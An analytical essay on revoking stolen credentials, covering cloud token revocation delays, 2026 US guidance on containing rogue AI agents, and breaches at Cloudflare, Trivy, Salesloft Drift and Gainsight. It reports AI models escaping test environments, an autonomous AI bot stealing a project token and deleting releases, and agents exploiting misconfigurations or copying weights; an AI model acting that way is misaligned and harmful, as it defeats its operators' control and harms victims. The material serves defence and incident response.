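Attackers' use of AI has made it riskier for responders to wait. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports on a CISA alert of 30 November about tools that use AI agents to carry out attacks. According to CISA, attackers using these tools rely on the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as before, but they can work faster, attack more organisations, and try a greater variety of routes. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency had seen intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, and urged tighter access controls and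 advance authorization.

An attacker's speed is clearly a reason to revoke early. Trying many routes complicates the response, because the attacker is more likely to have a second way in by the time responders close the first. Responders probably have to immediately revoke the access they know about and keep searching for more, even though the attacker may notice.

Revoking in a hurry can also cut off too much. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that existing frameworks such as NIST's don't adequately deal with AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe and whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control, and it proposes judging AI systems on both observability and controllability. An organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend the whole system. This is a good argument for reviewability, even if stopping the harm comes first, because operators who know which agents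 are affected can leave the others running.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

The delay before a revocation takes full effect varies a lot between platforms. These are the figures in the providers' documentation as of 2025:

| What the operator does | When access ends |
|---|---|
| Revokes a user's refresh tokens in Microsoft Entra ID | When the current access token expires, by default 60 to 90 minutes after issue |
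| Does the same for an application with Microsoft's "continuous access evaluation" | Almost at once, though it can take up to 15 minutes |
| Removes a Microsoft "managed identity", an account for software, from a group or role | Possibly several hours later |
| Lets a temporary session for an Amazon Web Services (AWS) role expire | 15 minutes to 12 hours after it began, depending on the settings |
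| Removes an account from a resource's access policy in Google Cloud | Usually within 2 minutes, sometimes 7 or more |
| Removes an account from a group in Google Cloud | Usually within several minutes, sometimes hours |

A thief who steals a fresh 90-minute Microsoft token could keep using it for well over an hour after the revocation, which is plenty of time to download a customer database.

Continuous access evaluation shortens the delay by having the login service notify applications when an administrator disables an account or revokes its tokens. The applications then reject the account's access tokens before they expire. Microsoft lets these tokens last for up to 28 hours because it no longer relies on their expiry to end access. But this works only if the application supports it.

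Software agents can be slower to cut off than people. Microsoft caches the tokens of managed identities for around 24 hours, and its documentation says operators can't force an early refresh. So an agent may still have a permission hours after an operator removes it.

AWS lets operators work around the problem for temporary sessions by attaching a rule to the role that denies every request from a session that began before a chosen time. The tokens remain valid but no longer permit anything. As with stopping a forwarder, the operator doesn't have to know who holds them. The rule also cuts off every legitimate program using the role until that program starts a new session. A thief who can start a new session also regains access, so the operator has to prevent the thief from starting one.

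According to Google, an access token normally lasts an hour, but removing the account from a resource's policy, which works much like an ACL, usually takes effect in about two minutes. If the operators know which resource they most need to protect, editing its policy may therefore stop the thief sooner than waiting for the token to expire. If the token gives access to hundreds of resources, the operators first have to identify them.

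### NIST's advice on rogue AI agents

In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which covers incidents in which the agent itself is the problem. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It followed a summer in which several AI companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

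The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. They exclude actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, since the attacker directed those. A thief's use of the billing agent's token wouldn't qualify either, because the agent has done nothing. The NSA's (2026) examples of harm from control incidents include agents moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems or exploiting weaknesses to break into them.

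NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to limit each agent's access to what its task requires and, where possible, to restrict its network connections to an approved list. They also ask operators to map the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, especially channels through which it could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without monitoring.

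Such a map covers much more than an access list, which shows only what operators have allowed. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so even an accurate access list may well understate what an agent can reach.

Operators should build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity, and be ready to use them after a near-miss as well as an incident. They should also decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, and build systems that enforce those decisions automatically.

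The document numbers collecting and analysing evidence as practice 5 and shutting down the undesired activity as practice 6. A sensible reading is that operators should record evidence continuously, so that they already have it when they stop the agent, rather than finish practice 5 before starting practice 6. The agencies want operators to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, and they put so much weight on rapid termination that it would be odd to let an agent continue until someone had analysed its logs. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, puts "then" between the two practices, which suggests a strict sequence, but the agencies' own overview doesn't include that word.

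Johnson reports that the guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after a briefing on the risks. That seems reasonable for restarting. In an emergency stop, the harm could occur before the briefing ends, so executives would do better to approve the automatic responses beforehand.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some merit, because the agencies wrote mainly for the organisations that run the agents. The guidance does tell operators to coordinate with affected parties (Practice 8) and to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. But a company that finds an intruder in its systems may not know that it is an AI agent, let alone whose. The company can still use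 general advice such as the guide by Nelson and colleagues, which is for most organisations, whatever their size or sector.

The victim can revoke the credentials that the agent used on its systems, but only the agent's operator can shut the agent down. If the agent has copied the victim's passwords somewhere, the operator can't cancel them. The victim has to replace them, and may need the operator's log to know which ones the agent took.

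## Credentials missed in a mass rotation: Cloudflare in 2023 and Trivy in 2026

When a thief may have copied many credentials at once, operators usually rotate them by issuing replacements and canceling the old ones. A common argument for keeping a good list of credentials is that nobody can revoke one they can't find. Two failed rotations support part of this argument. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects other companies' websites, replaced thousands of credentials in 2023 but missed four. The maintainers of Trivy, a free security scanner, spent several days replacing theirs in 2026, and an attacker may have stolen the new ones during that time. A better list would have prevented Cloudflare's failure, but not necessarily Trivy's.

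### The four that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare uses Okta, a company that manages logins for other organisations. On 18 October 2023 an intruder used a token stolen from Okta to get into Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare (2023) wrote that month that it had detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta warned it, and that its responders had identified the "complete scope of compromise" and contained it.

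They had not. As Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, later explained, the Okta theft had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. The company meant to replace them all, but left four unchanged:

- a token that gave Moveworks, an outside software service, remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which holds its internal wiki, bug database and source code
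- an account that Smartsheet, another outside service, used with administrator rights over the bug database
- an account for the source code store
- an account for an Amazon cloud environment that held no customer data and had no access to Cloudflare's network

Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, Cloudflare had replaced 99.8% of the exposed credentials.

The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, almost four weeks after the theft. They failed to log in to Okta and Cloudflare's customer dashboard, and the Amazon account worked but got them no further. The next day they used the Moveworks token to get through the gateway in front of Atlassian, then the Smartsheet account to get into the wiki and bug database. They searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages. They also read 36 bug tickets, including some about replacing secrets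 and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. A team that keeps a list of credentials still to be replaced should store it somewhere the stolen credentials don't give access to.

On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so they could get back in if Cloudflare removed Smartsheet's access. Six days later they installed Sliver, a remote-control program, on the Atlassian server. They viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left its systems, so it assumed they had.

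The intruder tried to get into many other systems and failed, which Prince and colleagues credit to Cloudflare's access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys. One target was a server in a São Paulo data centre that was not yet in use. That attempt failed even though Cloudflare wasn't enforcing its access control list there.

The security team discovered the intruder on 23 November through an automatic alert. The intruder had added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group at 15:58, and the alert reached the team two minutes later. Responders disabled the Smartsheet account at 16:35 and the fake employee's account at 17:23. The last sign of the intruder came at 10:44 the next morning, about 18 hours after the first account was disabled, and responders removed Sliver at 11:59.

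### Whether a list or a faster cut would have helped

Cloudflare's staff did not rotate the four credentials because they believed nobody was using them. This was a poor reason to keep them, since cancelling unused credentials would have disrupted nothing. If a service did depend on them, it would have stopped working and somebody would probably have complained.

The mistake also weakens the argument about finding credentials, because somebody at Cloudflare apparently knew these four existed. The staff were wrong about whether anyone used them. An ACL doesn't record use, but an activity log can show when each credential was last used.

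A correct ACL could also have helped by showing that Smartsheet was an administrator of the bug database. A reviewer might then have asked why an outside service needed that much power. Without those rights, the intruder probably couldn't have created the fake employee or installed Sliver, though they could still have read much of the wiki. Cloudflare caught the intruder by watching an access list for changes.

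Instant transitive revocation would have helped on 23 November. The intruder had created the fake employee's account through the Smartsheet account, so revoking that account and everything derived from it would have disabled both accounts at 16:35 instead of 48 minutes apart. It might not have stopped Sliver, a program already running on the server with its own connection to the intruder.

Cloudflare had reason to act in October, but cancelling everything that depended on Okta then would probably not have been enough. The intruder failed to log in to Okta on 14 November and got into Atlassian the next day without it. The four credentials seem to have worked independently of Okta, so Cloudflare would have had to cancel them separately.

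Once the intruder had copied the wiki pages and source code, neither a list of credentials nor faster revocation could have recovered them, so Cloudflare tried to make the stolen information useless. It searched the 76 repositories for secrets and replaced those it found. In a project named Code Red, which ran from 27 November to 5 January, a large part of its technical staff replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 of them. They also examined 4,893 systems and wiped and restarted every machine in the global network. Cloudflare replaced the equipment in São Paulo as well, although the manufacturers had found nothing wrong with it.

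The second rotation needed a list of production credentials, but nobody had to guess which ones the thief had or whether anyone used them. That made it much safer than the first, though it didn't prevent Cloudflare from losing data through a supplier's stolen tokens in 2025.

### Two break-ins at Trivy

Trivy checks software for known security holes. The company Aqua Security develops it publicly on GitHub, where automated jobs called workflows test the code and publish new versions. Many of these workflows used a token belonging to aqua-bot, an account for software rather than a person.

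In late February 2026, an attacker proposed a change to Trivy's code. One workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's permissions, and the code copied aqua-bot's token from the machine's memory. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) found that at least 33 workflows across Aqua's GitHub projects used this token.

The attacker was apparently an AI agent. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot whose GitHub profile described it as a security research agent running on a Claude model. *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert, 2026) gives the lead maintainer's timeline, which is based on GitHub's audit logs. Someone started using the token without permission at 12:01 UTC on 27 February. Just after midnight on 1 March, a script deleted most of Trivy's published versions, and an empty project took Trivy's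 place.

The maintainers restored the project that day, disclosed the attack and rotated credentials. But on 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, an attacker again controlled aqua-bot. The attacker published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and tampered with two helper programs that run Trivy inside other projects' workflows.

Users often fetch these helpers by a version label, expecting the same label to always deliver the same code. The attacker redirected 76 of the 77 labels on one helper, trivy-action, to code that stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the usual results. More than 10,000 GitHub workflows referred to trivy-action, according to Proulx.

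The attacker also used aqua-bot to delete the discussion where users were sharing information about the attacks. When a new discussion opened, 47 accounts filled it with generic praise within 12 seconds.

Three days later, on 22 March, the attacker published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software, and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker had regained access after the company's initial containment. The company found no sign that the attacker had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems with separate credentials.

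### Missed, or replaced too slowly?

The maintainers and their employer explain the failed rotation differently. In GitHub's advisory about the attack, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the maintainers write that the rotation was "not atomic", meaning they didn't revoke all the credentials at once. The process took a few days, and an attacker with one working token could have used it to steal the replacements.

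Suppose a thief has copied tokens A and B. On Monday the operators cancel A and store a new A where their workflows can use it. On Tuesday the thief uses B, which still works, to run a workflow that reveals the new A. On Wednesday the operators replace B. They have now replaced every token on a complete list, but the thief still has access through the new A.

Even with a better list, the operators have to cancel both old tokens before they store either replacement where the other old token could reach it. They also have to fix the original vulnerability, or the thief can steal the replacements the same way.

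Aqua Security says the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and left some stolen credentials valid, which would be much the same failure as Cloudflare's. The maintainers say only that the attacker "could have" stolen replacement secrets, and both explanations may be true. Microsoft (2026) also links the March attack to access from the earlier incident, and NVD's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats the maintainers' explanation. Neither source establishes which failure let the attacker back in.

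The outside evidence is unclear too. Proulx first wrote that nobody had replaced aqua-bot's token, then corrected himself. Another researcher, Adnan Khan, had noticed that one of Aqua's scheduled jobs failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March, then recovered, as you would expect if someone cancelled the old token before giving the job a new one. Proulx puts the change at around 06:08 UTC on 28 February.

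But in the maintainer's timeline, the mass deletion came 18 hours after that, and Robert attributes it to the stolen token. The attacker may have had a second working credential, or the job may have failed for some other reason. The bot claimed to have revoked the token, which would explain the failures but not the later deletion.

There are also signs that Aqua didn't have a complete list of its credentials, so Trivy isn't a clear example of operators who knew what to revoke and were only too slow. Robert reports that a former employee revoked the token for publishing Trivy's code editor add-on after the attacker had used it to release malicious versions. Proulx found that Aqua had never replaced a key it had used since 2019 to sign some Trivy packages. The signing key doesn't explain the second attack, though, because it wouldn't have let anyone back into GitHub.

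### What the second break-in cost

The malicious code was available for about three hours in Trivy itself and twelve in trivy-action. The best-documented loss is the European Commission's, described by CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The Commission had received the malicious version through its normal software updates. On 19 March the attacker stole a key to the Amazon cloud account behind the Commission's public websites and used it to create a second key for an existing user.

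The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March. It disabled the keys the next day, but by then the attacker had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data came from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. An extortion group published the data on 28 March.

Transitive revocation, which cancels a key along with everything made from it, might have reduced the Commission's loss. Aqua published guidance for users on 20 March. If the Commission had responded by replacing only the key exposed to Trivy, the attacker's second key would still have worked. Transitive revocation would have disabled both keys, possibly before much of the data left. But the Commission would first have had to know that it was running the malicious version, and CERT-EU says it was doing so unwittingly.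 An up-to-date software inventory would have helped more here than an access list.

Aqua's revocation options were more limited. Before February, a correct access list might have led the company to question why one token could change so many projects, and to split it into narrower ones. The list wouldn't have revealed the vulnerability that let the attacker steal the token, because the flaw was in how a workflow handled code from outsiders.

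Instantly revoking every credential on 1 March, including those the team had forgotten, would have prevented the second attack under either explanation. By 19 March, revoking aqua-bot's token could stop the attacker from publishing more malicious code but could not remove what was already there. Aqua Security says it identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, yet the altered trivy-action labels kept delivering malicious code for another nine hours.

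Neither a list nor revocation at Aqua could have cancelled the credentials that the malicious code stole from users, so each user had to replace their own. The effects continued for months. In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* described a large leak connected to LiteLLM, a software package for working with AI models, and traced the theft of cloud keys to a poisoned security scanner.

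### One switch for everything

Like a forwarder, a switch that cancelled everything a single system had issued would save operators from having to find each credential. At Cloudflare, the gateway in front of Atlassian might have served as such a switch. If the company had cancelled every service token there in October, the Moveworks token would have stopped working, and the intruder would have lost the route they used on 15 November. Every other outside service that connected this way would also have lost access until it received a new token. Cloudflare would have had to cut off the Amazon account separately.

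Trivy's credentials came from several places too. The workflow that published new versions used tokens for GitHub, Docker Hub and Amazon, as well as the signing key. Cancelling every credential at GitHub would not have affected the Docker Hub token. The maintainers say the attacker used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials on 22 March, after the first containment effort.

So operators with a single switch still need a list, but a much shorter one. It has to include every system that issues credentials, which might be a dozen, rather than every credential, which might be thousands.

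Canceling every credential at once also makes mistakes easier to notice. If the team forgets to issue a replacement, something breaks and its owner complains, whereas a credential missed in a one-by-one rotation keeps working and nobody finds out until a thief uses it. Some downtime is usually better than a second break-in.

The downtime can still be considerable. After the March attacks, Aqua locked down all the automated jobs, service accounts and tokens in its open-source organisation. A maintainer, itaysk (2026), later announced in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that no previously issued credential was still valid. The team was resuming work gradually, starting with the vulnerability data the scanner depends on. Sharma reports that removing the malicious labels also broke users' workflows that relied on them.

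Others cut off more than they needed to. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident*, only a small number of its projects used trivy-action. But while it investigated, the foundation disabled every outside helper it had previously allowed based on GitHub's verification of the creator. It warned projects that their builds might fail and that they would have to request approval for the helpers they needed.

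Fear of this kind of disruption may help explain why people leave credentials working even after somebody has found them. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, reported that 64% of the working secrets it found in 2022 still worked in January 2026 (The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break*, 2026). *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that more than half a million working credentials were in public code. Finding a credential is evidently not enough to get it revoked, because its owner also has to know what depends on it or be willing to find out by turning it off.

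Trivy's maintainers should have been willing on 1 March to go a few days without releasing new versions or fresh vulnerability data. That would have been a nuisance, but much less harmful than distributing credential-stealing malware to their users. Cloudflare had more reason for caution, because cancelling thousands of credentials at once might have disrupted its customers' websites, but it could have started with the four it thought were unused.

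## The Salesloft Drift token theft of August 2025

On 20 August 2025, the software companies Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active token that connected Drift, an AI chat product, to its customers' Salesforce records. Cloudflare in 2023 and Trivy's maintainers in 2026 failed to cut off access this completely. Cancelling every token ended the thieves' access to Salesforce without anyone having to work out which tokens they had, but it came too late to protect the records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's advisory on the incident, found that the thieves had been copying records from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The thieves then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable those passwords and keys.

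### How one theft opened hundreds of companies

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors and turn the interested ones into sales leads. Many of these companies use Salesforce to store customer records, such as contact details, sales and support tickets. To pass leads to Salesforce, Drift needed a token for each company's Salesforce system.

SecurityWeek reports that, according to Salesloft, the intruders had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

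The thieves could use a customer's token to send requests directly to Salesforce, which treated the requests as coming from Drift. Austin Larsen of Google told Cybersecurity Dive that his team knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) reported that the theft affected "a small number" of customers. About 30 companies, including several that sell security products, have publicly confirmed that it affected them.

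### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of what the thieves did in its Salesforce system. They first logged in at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and a second later requested a list of every type of record. Over the next two days they counted the accounts, contacts and users, studied how Cloudflare's staff handled support cases, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. After a break of about two days, they returned on 16 August to count the cases.

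On 17 August, after four and a half days of preparation, the attackers switched to a different network address and started a bulk export at 11:11:56. By 11:15:18, less than three and a half minutes later, they had the text of Cloudflare's support cases. They deleted the export job 24 seconds after that to hide what they had done.

Cloudflare did not find out until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August. Two days later, Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account, revoked the associated secrets and removed all Salesloft software from its systems.

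### What the first revocation covered

The revocation on 20 August protected customers who didn't yet know they were at risk, as stopping a forwarder would have. Cloudflare's Drift token stopped working three days before Cloudflare heard about the theft, and the restaurant software company Toast didn't discover its own loss until 26 August.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the thieves took tokens not only for Salesforce but also for Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and Amazon's storage service. CyberScoop found that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe.

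On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that this was wrong. The thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, another Drift connection, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Revoking those tokens on 20 August would not have protected the emails already read, but it would have kept the thieves from using the tokens to read more over the next eight days.

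The companies cut off access in several steps:

| Date | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's existing tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce | Any connection between Drift and Salesforce, even with new tokens |
| 28 August | Google | Drift Email's tokens, and the link between Google Workspace and Drift |
| 28 August, later in the day | Salesforce | Every other Salesloft product's connection to Salesforce |
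| Early September | Salesloft | Drift itself |

A thief who had copied a token for Slack or Azure could use it without Drift, so taking Drift offline would not have stopped them. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised and to revoke and replace the credentials for each connected service.

For each customer, the thieves had Drift's whole row of the access matrix, which covered every service Drift was connected to, and the first revocation removed access to only one. Revoking the rest required a list of those services. Each customer could find one on Drift's settings page, where Google told them to look. Salesloft presumably had the same information, and OAuth's revocation standard lets a client ask the server that issued a token to cancel it. So Salesloft could probably have had many of the other tokens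 cancelled on 20 August if it had suspected that the thieves had them.

In the notice it published that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security points out, didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. An administrator who read the notice would have had little reason to check the logs or replace any passwords.

Asking customers to reconnect was also risky, because it gave Drift new tokens before anyone had established how the thieves got the old ones. Salesloft announced only on 27 August that it had hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, to find the cause. If the thieves still had access to Drift's Amazon environment, they could have taken the new tokens too, as may have happened to Trivy's maintainers. Nobody has reported a theft of the new Drift tokens, but Salesforce was right to block Drift altogether on 28 August.

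### Passwords in the support tickets

Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. They looked for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores large amounts of company data. Such searches are easy to automate because the identifiers of long-term Amazon keys contain the letters "AKIA", and a Snowflake credential is likely to appear near the service's web address. Google advised victims to search their own records for the same strings and replace any credentials they found.

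A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the stolen data included victims' secrets (*At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). The thieves may have started trying such secrets well before 20 August. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, they used Trufflehog, a free program that finds and checks secrets, to test a Cloudflare customer's token, which didn't work. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer.

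Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send secrets to its support staff, but some paste keys or logs into a ticket when they ask for technical help. After the theft, Cloudflare's staff wrote tools to search the stolen text for strings that matched the pattern of a Cloudflare secret or looked too random to be ordinary writing. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which programs use to operate a customer's account. The staff replaced each token as soon as they found it, and saw no suspicious activity involving them. The thieves had already had the tokens for nine days when this work began on 26 August, so Cloudflare and its customers were probably lucky.

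Suppose one of the 104 tokens belonged to a bakery that had pasted it into a ticket. Nobody had ever given Drift access to the bakery's Cloudflare account, so a transitive revocation starting from Drift would not have reached the token, even with a perfect record of every delegation. The account's access list would not have mentioned Drift either. The only connection was the text of the ticket, so somebody had to search that text to find the token.

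Cloudflare could replace these tokens because it had issued them. If the bakery had pasted in an Amazon key instead, Cloudflare could only have warned the bakery to replace it. Cloudflare formally notified all affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft, and told them to consider anything they had shared in a ticket compromised. An Amazon key in one of those tickets could have kept working throughout those 16 days.

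The theft also put credentials in email at risk. The software company Elastic found that the thieves may have had access to one mailbox through Drift Email, though they had not got into its Salesforce system. A few of the messages contained credentials that might still have worked, so Elastic had to warn the affected customers and get those credentials replaced.

### Working out what the thieves took

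The thieves removed the main evidence of the theft at Cloudflare by deleting the export job, but Cloudflare's investigators reconstructed the theft from other logs. Larsen and colleagues found that the deletions had not affected the logs at other victims either. They advised companies to check Salesforce's records of the queries that Drift's account had run, and to ask Salesforce for the thieves' exact queries.

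From the queries, Cloudflare could tell which data to search for secrets and which customers to warn. The thieves had exported the text of the cases but no attachments. Cloudflare concluded that the exposure was limited to cases, although its timeline includes a query for the names and contact details of up to 20 users.

If all Cloudflare had was a list of what Drift could read, it would have had to assume that the thieves had taken everything on it, including records they had only counted.

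A list of integrations also helped companies recognize that they should investigate. Nobody had notified Elastic that the theft affected it, but the company investigated because it knew it used Drift, and so found the exposed mailbox. A company that had forgotten about an old connection to Drift would have had no reason to check.

### What a list or a faster cut would have changed

Customers could have greatly reduced the damage if they had read a correct access list beforehand and removed access that Drift didn't need. A product that collects sales leads probably doesn't need to read support tickets. If Cloudflare had noticed and withdrawn that permission, the thieves might still have got some contact details, but not the tickets or the 104 tokens in them.

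Some companies had less to lose because they had limited or ended Drift's access beforehand, which didn't require them to foresee the theft. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) explains that Sophos, a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Secureworks, another security company covered by the advisory, had shut down its Drift account and all the connections in April.

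Such a review has to cover what each product can read, because a list showing only that Drift has access to Salesforce looks normal. Each customer also has to do its own review. The number of security companies among the victims suggests that many organisations don't review their connections this carefully, even when they know they should.

Instant transitive revocation on 20 August would have changed less, because the known thefts from Salesforce had already ended, though it could have cut off Drift's tokens for every service eight days sooner. On 12 August, the evening of the first login, it would have protected all of Cloudflare's tickets. By then a program using Drift's token was connecting from an unfamiliar address and listing every type of record, but nobody was watching for this.

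An alert for large exports would probably have come too late for a human to act on, because the export took three minutes. An alert for logins from unfamiliar addresses would have given Cloudflare more than four days to respond. Cloudflare now recommends both alerts, along with restrictions that make Salesforce accept a token only from approved network addresses. Unless the thieves could also send requests from an approved address, such a restriction could have stopped the theft at the first login, without anyone noticing them or revoking anything.

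Neither a list nor revocation could have recovered the data once the thieves had it. Cloudflare could replace the 104 tokens, but not its customers' names and phone numbers, which criminals can use for years to write convincing fraudulent messages.

### Gainsight in November 2025

Three months later, thieves used tokens from Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships, to get into Salesforce customers' records. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's network addresses. It revoked all active tokens for the connection and removed Gainsight from its app store. The next day, Salesforce confirmed that it had revoked both access and refresh tokens for Gainsight's published applications, according to ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach*.

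The Gainsight breach looked like a direct consequence of the Drift theft. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) reports that Gainsight had already confirmed it was one of the Drift victims. According to Hackread's *ShinyHunters Breach Gainsight Apps on Salesforce, Claim Data from 1000 Firms*, the criminal group ShinyHunters boasted that it had used credentials from the Drift theft to break into Gainsight. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* presented the connection as fact.

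The investigation's evidence doesn't establish this. Gainsight's chief technology officer, Prem Parameswaran, writes in *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* that somebody claiming to be the thief emailed Mandiant a file of 285 Salesforce tokens on 20 November 2025. The tokens dated from October 2017 to August 2023. By late November, only about 23% of them were still in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the rest over the years. The investigators couldn't find the full set in any backup either. They concluded that somebody had collected it around August 2023, but never identified the source.

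If someone collected the tokens two years before the Drift theft, the Drift thieves can't have simply copied them from Gainsight's live systems in August 2025. Gainsight's logs covered the previous year, including August, and Mandiant found no sign in them that the tokens had come from Gainsight. But the logs may have had gaps, since the remedial work included turning on logging for two of Gainsight's data systems, according to its *Mandiant Investigation Summary*. Someone could also have used a password from the Drift data to open an old copy of the tokens stored elsewhere.

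The Drift theft may have led to the Gainsight incident, but nobody has shown that it did, and the technical similarities don't settle the question either. Both incidents' lists of suspicious activity include a program using the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", but Google had published that name in August, so anyone could have copied it. Recorded Future's *The Salesforce-Gainsight Security Incident* traced some of the network addresses to a campaign in August. One address appears in both Google's list for Drift and Gainsight's list, but Google identifies it as an exit point of Tor, a network that many unrelated people use to hide their location.

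Revocation was more useful this time because the thieves were still active. Gainsight found that the thieves had tested about 250 tokens on 22 October and used the working ones to get into customers' Salesforce systems between 16 and 19 November. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, gives a longer period of unauthorised access, from 23 October to 19 November. TechRadar reported that Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce systems that might be affected. Gainsight's chief executive wrote in the company's *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that he knew of only "a handful" of customers whose data was affected.

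An ordinary access list would have shown that Gainsight had access. A list that also gave each token's age would have been more useful, because it might have led someone to ask why a token from 2017 still worked. These tokens were standing grants, but Gainsight has since made its tokens change every few hours, limited each refresh token to one use, and restricted the network addresses its tokens work from. A file of two-year-old tokens should now be useless, even if nobody has reviewed or revoked anything.

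FINRA reports that Salesforce's activity records remained intact after the revocation, so customers could still investigate what the thieves had done. Gainsight's logs were much less useful for this because the thieves had gone directly to Salesforce. Gainsight's logs also went back only a year, so they couldn't show how anyone had obtained the tokens in 2023.

### What the blanket revocations cost

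In both incidents, customers lost services they relied on, including many customers whose data the thieves never touched. After the Drift theft, Salesforce disconnected all Salesloft products from 28 August to 7 September, and kept Drift disconnected after that. Martin reports in *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline to 'Build Security' Following Hack Targeting Salesforce Customers* that Salesloft's users could keep working during this time, but only with the customer data last copied from Salesforce. Companies that used Drift lost the chatbot on their websites. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce system and spent several days reconnecting them with new secrets, which it now replaces weekly.

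The Gainsight revocation was more disruptive. Krempges's archived *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* (2025), written for Gainsight's customers, lists five products that could no longer read or write Salesforce data. Customers who normally logged in to Gainsight through Salesforce had to log in another way. Some automated jobs unrelated to Salesforce also failed until Gainsight fixed them the next day.

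Zendesk, Gong.io and HubSpot then suspended their own connections to Gainsight, and Google disabled Google account logins to Gainsight. Salesforce approved the reconnection of Gainsight's main product on 10 December, three weeks after the revocation (Krempges, 2025, *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*). The HubSpot and Gong.io connections returned about a week later, and the Zendesk connection returned on 24 December. Some customers also had to replace keys for other services by 13 February 2026 or lose those connections.

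Some of this revocation was unnecessary. One of the disconnected products, Staircase, ran on separate infrastructure, and investigators found no sign of an intruder there. Each stolen token gave access to only one customer's Salesforce system, so in principle Salesforce could have revoked only the stolen tokens.

But Salesforce didn't know on 19 November which tokens those were. It had identified three affected customers, and two days later it had a longer list. If it had cut off only the first three, the thieves could have kept using the other customers' tokens. The file of 285 tokens that arrived on 20 November wasn't a reliable list either, since it came from someone claiming to be the thief, who might have withheld some.

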